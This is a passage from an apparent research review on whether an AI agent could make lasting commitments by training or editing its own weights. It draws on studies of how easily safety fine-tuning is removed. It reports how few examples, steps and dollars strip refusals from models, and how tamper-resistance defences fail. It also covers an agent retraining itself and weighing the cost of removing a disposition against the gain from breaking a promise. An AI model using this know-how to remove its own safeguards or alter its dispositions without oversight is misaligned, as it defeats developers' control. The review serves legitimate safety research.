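Endless reasoning is an even bigger problem in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model from the same family with under a billion weights. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that when the model reasoned step by step, it finished only one or two of 500 mathematics answers within a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored 15.4%.

Syed collected problems the model had solved with step-by-step reasoning switched off, rewrote its answers in the step-by-step format, and fine-tuned only a few chosen weights on them. Changing 140 of the model's 873 million weights raised the score to 39.0%, and changing 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes. With 1,398 weights, 50 examples were enough. The choice of weights mattered when few were changed. Changing 1,398 random weights gave a score of only 16.3%, but changing 139,750 random weights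 worked almost as well as changing the chosen ones.

Syed then found that most of the changed weights in the 1,398-weight edit multiply a handful of internal signals that hardly vary from one word to the next. If a signal is always close to 2, raising its weight by 0.1 adds about 0.2 to the output, whatever the text is about. So this part of the edit shifts the hidden state by nearly the same amount at every word. He confirmed this by taking an edit confined to those signals and replacing it with three fixed lists of numbers, added while the original model was running. Accuracy on 96 problems was about the same (45.8%, against 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% for the original model).

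The edits made an existing ability usable and taught the model very little mathematics. With step-by-step reasoning off, the original model scored 41.0%, and the edited versions scored about the same. The edited model didn't simply stop at every opportunity. It usually ended its reasoning at points where the original model would have ended it too, if it had reached them. The benefit carried over to school mathematics, which was not in the training data, but not to programming, where the edited model finished fewer answers than before.

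A promise has conditions, so it needs more than a push in one direction. The agent should pay Alice if she has played Nice and not otherwise. A fixed push could still help if the network already distinguishes the relevant situations and has some tendency to act as promised, just as the small model could already partly detect when it was done. It seems much less likely to create a new disposition with complicated conditions.

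Syed compared his edit with an earlier one by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, who had GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger OpenAI model, edit the same small model without gradients. That edit also has the form *W* − *αuuᵀW*, with *α* = 6, so it reverses the output along *u* and makes it five times as strong. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's largest edit 45.6%. Adding Syed's edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%. Adding it at full strength gave 49.7%, because the model stopped too soon, with the typical answer shrinking from 23,000 tokens to about 1,000. The two edits share only 58 changed weights. A later edit can therefore cancel much of what an earlier one did while changing few of the same weights, so an agent that edited its weights to keep a promise could not protect that promise just by leaving those weights alone.

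### Why a better score is not yet a promise

None of these studies tests whether a value or promise that a model installs in itself survives further training. SEAL's experiment with a stream of passages comes closest, but the model was storing facts, and it gradually forgot them. Fan and colleagues did not train their edited models further, and they measured the effects of the submitted edits only on mathematics, so the edits' other effects are unknown.

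Accuracy is also a convenient target, because a program can grade thousands of answers overnight. Fan and colleagues needed 3,920 answers from each version of the model to establish the 1.1-point gain. An agent testing whether it had become more likely to keep a promise that was against its interests would have few real cases to learn from. It would have to invent some, and it might behave differently in real ones.

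Direct edits are easy to reverse, which weakens them as commitments. Subtracting 0.5 from the same settings undoes the best edit from Fan's experiment. The layer-8 edit left 95% of the output along *u* in place, so adding back one nineteenth of what remains restores the old weights, apart from rounding. The cost *c* of undoing such an edit is close to zero for anyone who knows what it was. The exception is *α* = 1, which removes the output along *u* entirely, so nobody can calculate the old weights from the new ones. Even then, a saved copy would restore them, and retraining might bring the behaviour back.

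Fan and colleagues count it as an advantage that edits are reversible and that each is a short piece of code people can read. Readable code helps an agent trying to convince others, because they could at least check that the agent had made the edit it described. Fan and colleagues also recommend that a person approve every new version before anyone uses it. Under that rule, an agent could propose a commitment, but its operator would decide whether it took effect, so the other party would have to trust both the operator and the agent.

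## How much later training does it take to remove a trained disposition?

Later training can remove any disposition that an agent trains into its own weights, so the disposition's value as a commitment depends partly on how much training it takes to remove it. Researchers have not measured this for promises, but they have measured it many times for refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests. Companies train this tendency into their models through safety fine-tuning. It is a reasonable stand-in for a promise because it also has to hold under pressure to do the opposite.

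### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, covering 11 kinds of forbidden use, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5. The starting figures differ because each data set had its own system prompt.

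| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | – | 0% → 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The same training on Llama took five steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised ten answers.

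Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, which developers use to make models more useful. One pass through either weakened refusals far less than the ten harmful examples did, but it always weakened them somewhat. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest, so a test on other subjects would have missed much of the change. Later training might likewise remove one clause of a promise while the model still passes tests of the others.

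### Deliberate removal from newer models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Six kinds of tampering train the model on harmful data, and two train it on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the network's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights.

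For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit the results would be misleading, because training that made Qwen3-8B's answers as harmful as possible also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, which would leave it much less useful for causing harm. The limit also makes sense for commitment, because an agent gains little by escaping a promise if doing so ruins its own abilities.

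The harm measure, StrongREJECT, scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the method that worked best on it. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defences, this worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

The differences between ordinary models were small. In the Qwen3 family, models that had been through their developer's fine-tuning held up slightly better than those with pretraining alone. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 over the malicious methods, against 0.84 for its pretrained version. In the Llama 3 family the order was reversed. The fine-tuned models refused about as often as the pretrained ones, so the difference apparently arose because they wrote better answers. The score therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions, which is separate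 from how firmly it holds a disposition.

Five of the 21 models were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of these, TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Another variant, CRL, did no better than the undefended model against malicious training, but it resisted harmless training better (0.26 against 0.35).

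Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. None withstood the full set of methods without damaging the model. The defences looked better against weaker training, limited to 64 steps and to data that was only 2% harmful. Under this training, Qwen3-8B reached 0.56 with a defence called Booster at its default settings, and only 0.07 after they tuned those settings. Under full-strength training, every model they protected this way still reached at least 0.82.

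Developers of defences have tended to report much better results than outside testers find. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and co-authors, which found that papers on new defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers overcame the best ones in several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred steps for the best tamper-resistant "unlearning", which is training meant to remove an unwanted ability.

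### Erosion by harmless training

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: as released, with extra training on 256 refusals, and with extra training on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on harmless Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over two runs.

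| Model and extra refusals | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
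| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of the refusals when it updated all the weights. With LoRA, the loss was much smaller at first but grew with the amount of data. The kind of safety training made little difference. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama to refuse using preferences between answers, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the share of unsafe answers from 0% to 67%.

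But training on the 100 examples also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer who saw that drop would probably discard the new version and keep the old one, with its disposition intact. The Qwen result is more worrying for the durability of a commitment, because the model lost most of its refusals while its score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

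Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Safety Offset Learning*. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the models then scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. After training on openly harmful data, they scored between 4.59 and 4.74. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost most of its refusals in Guo's experiment.

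*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) also found little lasting loss of safety. The researchers trained four models with LoRA on five harmless data sets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. Both 8-billion-weight models finished about where they had started, and only the smallest model, which has a billion weights, was more harmful on average at the end.

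The use of LoRA explains part of the disagreement, but Guo and colleagues still measured 44.8% unsafe answers from the released Llama model after LoRA training on 5,000 examples. Other training settings also matter. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose with the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) until it levelled off. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers run most experiments of this kind only once, with one choice of settings, and that different AI judges can grade the same text differently. Harmless training can therefore remove nearly all of a model's tendency to refuse or nearly none of it, depending on details that a developer might choose for unrelated reasons.

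### The harmless data that do the most damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, sorted the Dolly examples by gradient size, which is roughly how much each example would change the model's weights. They trained copies of each model on 3,000 examples apiece. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the AdvBench requests before this training. Afterward it did so for 18.4% when trained on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% when trained on a random selection, and 5.8% when trained on examples with middling gradients. Llama-3.1-8B started at 3.2% and rose to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9% under the same three conditions.

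The damaging examples had harmless content, and many were classification tasks or questions with brief factual answers. Answers in the damaging group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middling group. A model that usually writes paragraphs has to change a lot to answer in one word.

Bach and colleagues also trained models on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. This is closer to how deployed models are treated, since a developer may update one many times. Unsafe answers averaged 36.7% across the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B, though the rates varied widely between stages. Training only on middling examples lowered these averages to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%.

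Some of this measured damage may not be real. Bach and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier, to judge the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on one-word answers often reply to harmful questions with a meaningless letter or word, which the same classifier tends to label unsafe. A meaningless reply to a request for a bomb recipe is harmless, but an agent that had promised to make a payment would break its promise if it gave such a reply instead of paying.

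Harmless data also weaken a disposition more when they train the model to act against it. Wang and colleagues found that training on harmless answers weakened refusal much more when learning to give them meant overriding the model's own inclination to refuse. An agent that had trained itself to keep a promise to share its profits might likewise stop sharing if its developer later trained it to negotiate harder, even if no training example mentioned the promise.

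### The effort of installing and removing

Developers use thousands to millions of examples for safety fine-tuning, according to Qi and colleagues, who needed only 10 to 100 to undo most of it. Guo's experiment allows a more exact comparison because the same researchers installed and removed the disposition. They installed it by training on 10,000 refusals, in five passes and batches of 20, which takes 2,500 steps. They removed it by training on 100 harmless examples in the same way, which takes 25 steps, though each step could move the weights further because the learning rate was two and a half times as high.

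Training on more refusals added little durability. After later training on harmless data, models trained on 10,000 refusals instead of 256 gave a smaller share of unsafe answers, down from 85.7% to 59.6% in Llama and from 72.4% to 67.5% in Qwen. The released Qwen model, with no extra refusals, did slightly better than both of these Qwen versions, at 63.6%. When the harmless data came from Dolly, the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals gave 64.5% unsafe answers, barely below the released version's 66.9%. An agent could therefore train itself on thousands of examples of a disposition and still be about as easy to retrain as before.

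Restoring a lost disposition can also take little training. Ten refusal examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

Removal costs little, even for larger models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Simon Lermen and co-authors used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes can be enough.

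### Two different threats to a promise

An agent has the strongest reason to remove a disposition when keeping its promise would mean giving up the most. To deter this, removal has to cost more than the agent would gain by breaking all the promises that depend on the disposition. A cost of $200 would protect only trivial promises. Even if the agent needed 40 runs at $200 each to find good settings, the total would be only $8,000. Damage to its other abilities would also help deter removal, but Hossain's results, which allow for at most a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro, suggest that a careful agent could keep this damage small.

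Later training can accidentally erode a trivial promise as easily as a vital one, whether or not anyone is tempted to break it. Making the promise harder to remove doesn't help if it only discourages people who want the promise gone. The other party cares about the chance that the promise survives. In the game from Miller and colleagues, with the payoffs used earlier, Alice should rely on the AGI only if it is at least 60% likely to reward her.

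Suppose the AGI's disposition worked perfectly at first and then eroded as refusal did in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals. After training of all the weights on 100 harmless examples, it would work 40% of the time, and Alice should play Mean. After LoRA training on the same examples it would work 89% of the time, and after LoRA training on 5,000 examples 69%, so Alice could still play Nice. If the disposition had worked only 70% of the time at first, the two LoRA figures would fall to about 62% and 48%. Whether Alice can rely on the promise would then depend on how much routine training the model had received since making it, which she may be unable to find out.

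An operator that wants the promise kept can counter erosion by testing the model after every update, then discarding versions that fail or retraining the disposition. Some defences in Hossain's study also resisted the weaker attacks, which resemble a careless update more than a determined attempt at removal. But testing and retraining require the operator to know about the promise and have good tests for it, and they don't protect the promise from the operator itself.

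### How well refusal stands in for a promise

Most of the tested models are small by current standards. The largest in Hossain's main comparison has 8 billion weights, and Guo's two have 7 and 8 billion. But size alone doesn't seem to make safety training harder to remove. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83. These were only preliminary checks, so it is still unclear how today's much larger leading models would behave.

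The weights of those leading models are mostly closed, so fewer people could remove a disposition. But some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Qi and colleagues used such a service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A customer who does this alters only a copy, so a promise made by the company's own model would survive. Closed weights don't stop the operator, or an agent with permission to retrain itself, from removing a disposition. An agent without that permission couldn't have made the commitment through its weights in the first place.

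Refusal may also be unusually easy to lose. Guo and colleagues also trained their models on science questions and the contents of news articles, then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, much smaller losses than those in refusal. But Llama had already scored 92.6% on the science questions before any of this training, so most of the accuracy it kept was not a result of the training. The news articles are a better comparison for Qwen, because training on them raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4 and the Alpaca examples lowered it only to 37.9. Llama gained just 1.6 points from the articles and then lost 6.4.

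Other kinds of changes have also proved fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. No experiment has yet trained a promise into a model and then trained the model on something else, so a trained promise might be as durable as Qwen's memory of the news or as fragile as its refusals.

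## Why does trained behaviour give way?

Whether a trained promise would be as fragile as a trained refusal depends on why refusals are fragile. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Safety training may change little more than the first words of an answer. The much larger pretraining data may pull a model back to its old behaviour. Later training may curve towards a few combinations of weights on which safety depends. Or a model may still recognise a harmful request but no longer refuse as a result. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several such explanations. They partly overlap, but they suggest different ways for an agent to make a promise last.

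### Training that reaches only the first words

A chat model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. In the pretrained Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training only needed to make that opening likely.

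Conversely, when the researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for the chat model, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens. They also compared the chat and pretrained versions token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The two versions differed much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over the rest.

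Some invented numbers show why this makes safety easy to lose. Suppose a pretrained model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and, having started, finishes it with probability 0.95, so it gives the harmful answer 76% of the time. Training that lowers the probability of starting to 0.01 cuts this to about 1% but leaves the probability of finishing unchanged. Later training only has to raise the probability of starting back to 0.8 to restore the 76% rate.

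Ordinary training methods do little to shape a model's behaviour beyond the opening of an answer. Example answers written by people don't start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so once its answers all open with refusals, training doesn't penalise what it would have written after a different opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get a stronger training signal under all the standard methods, because they influence the prediction of every later token.

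Fine-tuning on harmful examples also mainly affects the opening of the model's answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the first tokens of those answers produced the largest gradients. The share of harmful answers the model gave rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

If the opening of a response is the weak point, protecting it should preserve the model's safety. The researchers tested this by changing the fine-tuning program so that it pushed a token's probability up less the further it had already risen above its original value. Once a token had become ten times as likely as before, the program applied only 2% of the usual push if the token was among the second to fifth, and 89% if it came later. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

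| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The brake only slightly reduced performance on the harmless tasks, except in school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This is good evidence that the first tokens matter a great deal for refusal.

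Keeping a promise may depend less on the agent's opening words, because the agent might deliberate for pages before it pays. But if every training example began with the agent announcing that it would honour the deal, the training might do little more than make that announcement likely. The agent could then break the promise whenever it started differently, for example by calculating what the payment would cost.

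### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure and a much smaller data set can largely restore its behaviour from before fine-tuning. Elasticity consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour, and to return faster the further fine-tuning has moved it.

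Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. A model of limited size can't predict everything equally well. Predicting a huge data set slightly better saves more space in total than predicting a tiny one much better, so when new data arrives, the small data set loses most. Ji and colleagues express this with a formula modelled on the law for springs:

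*F* ∝ |*Dᵢ*| · Δ*D*ₖₗ

Here |*Dᵢ*| is the size of data set *i*, and Δ*D*ₖₗ is how much further the model's predictions have moved from that data set, measured by KL divergence. *F* is the same for every data set, as two springs joined end to end carry the same force. The larger data set acts like the stiffer spring, so the model's predictions move less from it.

Suppose an AI agent was pretrained on 1,000,000 documents and then trained a promise into itself with 1,000 more. A later update on a handful of new documents moves its predictions 0.001 units away from the pretraining data. Multiplying the number of documents by the distance moved gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 for pretraining. The product must be the same for the promise, so the predictions move 1,000/1,000 = 1 unit away from the promise data, a thousand times as far. If the agent had used 10,000 documents about the promise, the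 predictions would move 0.1 units away from them.

The theorem behind the formula determines these ratios only up to a constant factor. It assumes that the new data set is much smaller than the fine-tuning set, which is much smaller than the pretraining set. It also assumes that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Finally, it describes a model fitted to all three data sets together, whereas real training uses them one after another.

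To test whether models resist change, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on a data set in three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Returning to earlier behaviour was therefore easier, but the experiment doesn't show that the size of the pretraining data was the reason.

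To test rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models with more of the first training started out better but dropped faster and ended up worse. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models and in versions of one small model that had seen more pretraining text.

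These results only partly fit the spring analogy. The formula implies that a model fine-tuned on more data should lose less of its trained behaviour, but in the rebound experiments the models with more fine-tuning data lost more. Guo's experiments, in which training on many more refusals added only a little durability, don't resolve this conflict.

Bach and colleagues found more direct signs of a pull towards pretraining. The harmless examples with the largest gradients, which weakened refusals most, also left models closer to their pretrained versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the KL divergence from the pretrained version was 0.14 after training on these examples, compared with 0.18 after training on examples with medium-sized gradients. They also tested whether the most damaging examples push the weights back along the path that safety training took, and found modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41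 in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

A newer theory explains rebound without mentioning the size of the pretraining data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of each training step into a driving force from the new examples and a rebound force from the model's current state. Let *a* be the probability that the model behaves as intended. In the simplest version of their theory, where training on one token doesn't affect the others, the rebound force is

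−*a* · Σ*pᵢ*² + (1 − *a*) · Σ*qⱼ*²

where *pᵢ* are the probabilities of the possible next tokens in answers that keep the intended behaviour, and *qⱼ* are those in answers that don't. The sum of squares is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

Suppose an agent keeps its promise 90% of the time, and its promise-breaking answers open in ten equally likely ways. If its promise-keeping answers always open with the same word, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they also open in ten equally likely ways, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, less than a tenth as strong. (The resulting change in *a* also includes a factor of *a*(1 − *a*), so it starts slowly when the agent is nearly certain to keep its promise.) Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the data in fine-tuning experiments, and the results were consistent with this prediction.

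Ji and colleagues argue that the model reverts to its earlier behaviour because pretraining was so large, and a few thousand documents about a promise are too few to outweigh trillions of words. Huang and colleagues argue that any extreme and uniform behaviour tends to revert, including harmful behaviour, and that an agent can weaken the effect by varying its training examples. Varying the examples would be far easier than adding enough documents to offset pretraining, so it would be worth knowing which account is right.

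### A path that bends towards the sensitive weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with the puzzle of why teaching a model mathematics can weaken refusal. The model has billions of weights, and learning mathematics shouldn't need to disturb the ones that matter for refusal. A direction in the space of weights is a particular combination of changes to many weights. If refusal depended heavily on only 1,000 directions in a space of a billion weights, a step in a random direction would have about a millionth of its squared length along those 1,000, so it should do almost no harm.

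They answer that each training step follows the steepest downhill slope of the error on the new task, so its direction isn't random. That slope changes as the weights change, so training doesn't move in a straight line either. A walker who always takes the steepest way down may start out parallel to a cliff edge, but if the ground ahead tilts towards the cliff, the path will curve that way.

To make this precise, they use the Fisher information matrix *F*, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's output probabilities. For a small change Δ*θ* in the weights, the loss of a trained skill is about ½Δ*θ*ᵀ*F*Δ*θ*. The directions in which *F* is large are steep, or sharply curved, and a small movement along them does a lot of damage. The theory assumes that the model performs the skill perfectly before the new training starts (an appendix relaxes this) and that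 the quantities involved vary smoothly. It then sets three conditions, which together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The skill depends on a small number *d* of directions, each with a curvature of at least *λ*. The curvature in all other directions adds up to no more than a tiny amount *ε*.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the slope *g* of the new task's error is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. The part of *g* that lies along them has length at most *ε*.
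- **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the slope turns towards the sensitive directions. The rate of turning, weighted by how steep those directions are, is at least *γ*.

Let *t* be training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under these conditions, the weighted movement into the sensitive directions is at least *γt*²/2 − *εt*, minus an error of order *t*³. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so Springer and colleagues conclude that early in training it is at least proportional to

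*λγ*²*t*⁴.

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by sixteen, because *λγ*²(2*t*)⁴ = 16*λγ*²*t*⁴. A bound of 0.001 after ten steps becomes 0.016 after twenty and 0.256 after forty, if forty steps still count as early. The damage would be barely noticeable at first and then seem to increase suddenly.

The proof has a gap because its approximation of the damage leaves an error that can grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. The bound therefore holds only if that error is small. (The proof's bound is *γ*²*t*⁴, without *λ*, because *γ* already includes the curvature, but the factor of sixteen is the same.) If the sensitive directions shift during training, the coupling must also be strong enough to outweigh the shift.

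The experiments support part of the theory. In two models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, a few directions accounted for most of the curvature, as the first condition requires. The researchers also calculated how far each fine-tuning run moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice moved the weights much further than truly harmless data did, and did far more damage to safety. But 100 Alpaca examples chosen to be damaging didn't clearly stand out on this measure, even though they raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for random ones. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between this measure and the damage to safety. The researchers didn't calculate *γ*, because it would have taken too much computing, so the bending is untested.

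The theory's main lesson for an agent protecting a promise is that checking an update only at the start isn't enough. An operator might confirm that French lessons initially change the weights in a direction orthogonal to the promise, yet still lose the promise halfway through the course. Experiments by Guo and colleagues give this some support. They selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but training on them still raised the rate of unsafe answers to between 53% and 71%, depending on the selection method and the Llama version.

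Testing behaviour as the weights change may not give much warning either. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes a "safety basin", a region of weight settings where a model stays safe, with safety dropping sharply at the edge. A model near the edge could pass every test and then fail after a small further change to its weights.

### A signal that no longer decides the answer

Guo and colleagues instead think that safety training teaches a model to route its recognition of a harmful request to a refusal. On their account, harmless fine-tuning disturbs this routing but leaves the recognition in place.

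Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals and then on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They compared the safe model from the first stage with the damaged model from the second by converting each layer's output into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. In the safe model, the scores for refusal words, such as those in "I cannot", overtook the scores for compliant words in the late layers. In the damaged model, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliant scores rose earlier and higher.

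Next they copied the safe model's internal state after a chosen layer into the damaged model, just before it wrote its first token. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal. But the model does little more after that layer than turn the state into token scores, so this copy would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Those copies restored less, which suggests that the damaged model's late layers were weakening the restored preference for refusal.

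Starting the damaged model's answers with "I'm sorry" also brought back many refusals. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge behind refusal survives. But in experiments by Qi's team, a refusal prefix worked just as well on pretrained models with no safety training, so the surviving knowledge could have come from pretraining. The difference between 2.1% and 34.9% is better evidence that some effect of the extra safety training survived.

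If a promise failed in this way, the agent could still recognise a situation the promise covers and break it anyway. Inspectors who found that recognition inside the network could wrongly conclude that the agent would keep the promise. The repair might take little effort, though, as it did for refusals.

### Does safety have weights of its own?

Several of these ideas suggest that safety occupies an identifiable part of the network, which an agent might then protect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one, as they report in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. A subspace, as used in the title, is a set of directions and all their combinations.

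Researchers subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to find the directions along which the weights had changed most. Harmful fine-tuning and fine-tuning on mathematics acted on these directions to the same extent, although harmful fine-tuning should have acted on them more if they were specific to safety. The researchers also kept only the part of an update that lay along these directions and compared its effect with that of an equally large random part. The part from mathematics training improved mathematical performance more than the random part did, and the part from harmful training did more harm.

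Ponkshe and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the supposed safety directions from the update. The models' harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. In a third test, the updates from safety training and harmful training were never the pair that overlapped most, although harmful training undoes safety training. Harmful and harmless requests also produced heavily overlapping internal signals. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. Their tests cover only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in a more complicated way.

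This doesn't contradict the claim that refusal is sensitive to a few directions, because a direction can matter a great deal for both refusal and mathematics. But it does cast doubt on Springer's second condition. If mathematics training uses many of the same directions as safety training, it may not start at right angles to them, and the damage can begin at once without any bending. Springer and colleagues allow for this case, in which damage grows as *t*², so doubling the training time multiplies it by four instead of sixteen. Ponkshe and colleagues measured completed updates, whereas the condition concerns the first moment of training, so both could be right.

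Because of entanglement, an agent probably couldn't store a promise in a few weights, freeze them and go on learning as before. Freezing those weights would also limit changes to any other behaviour that depends on them.

### Which explanations fit together

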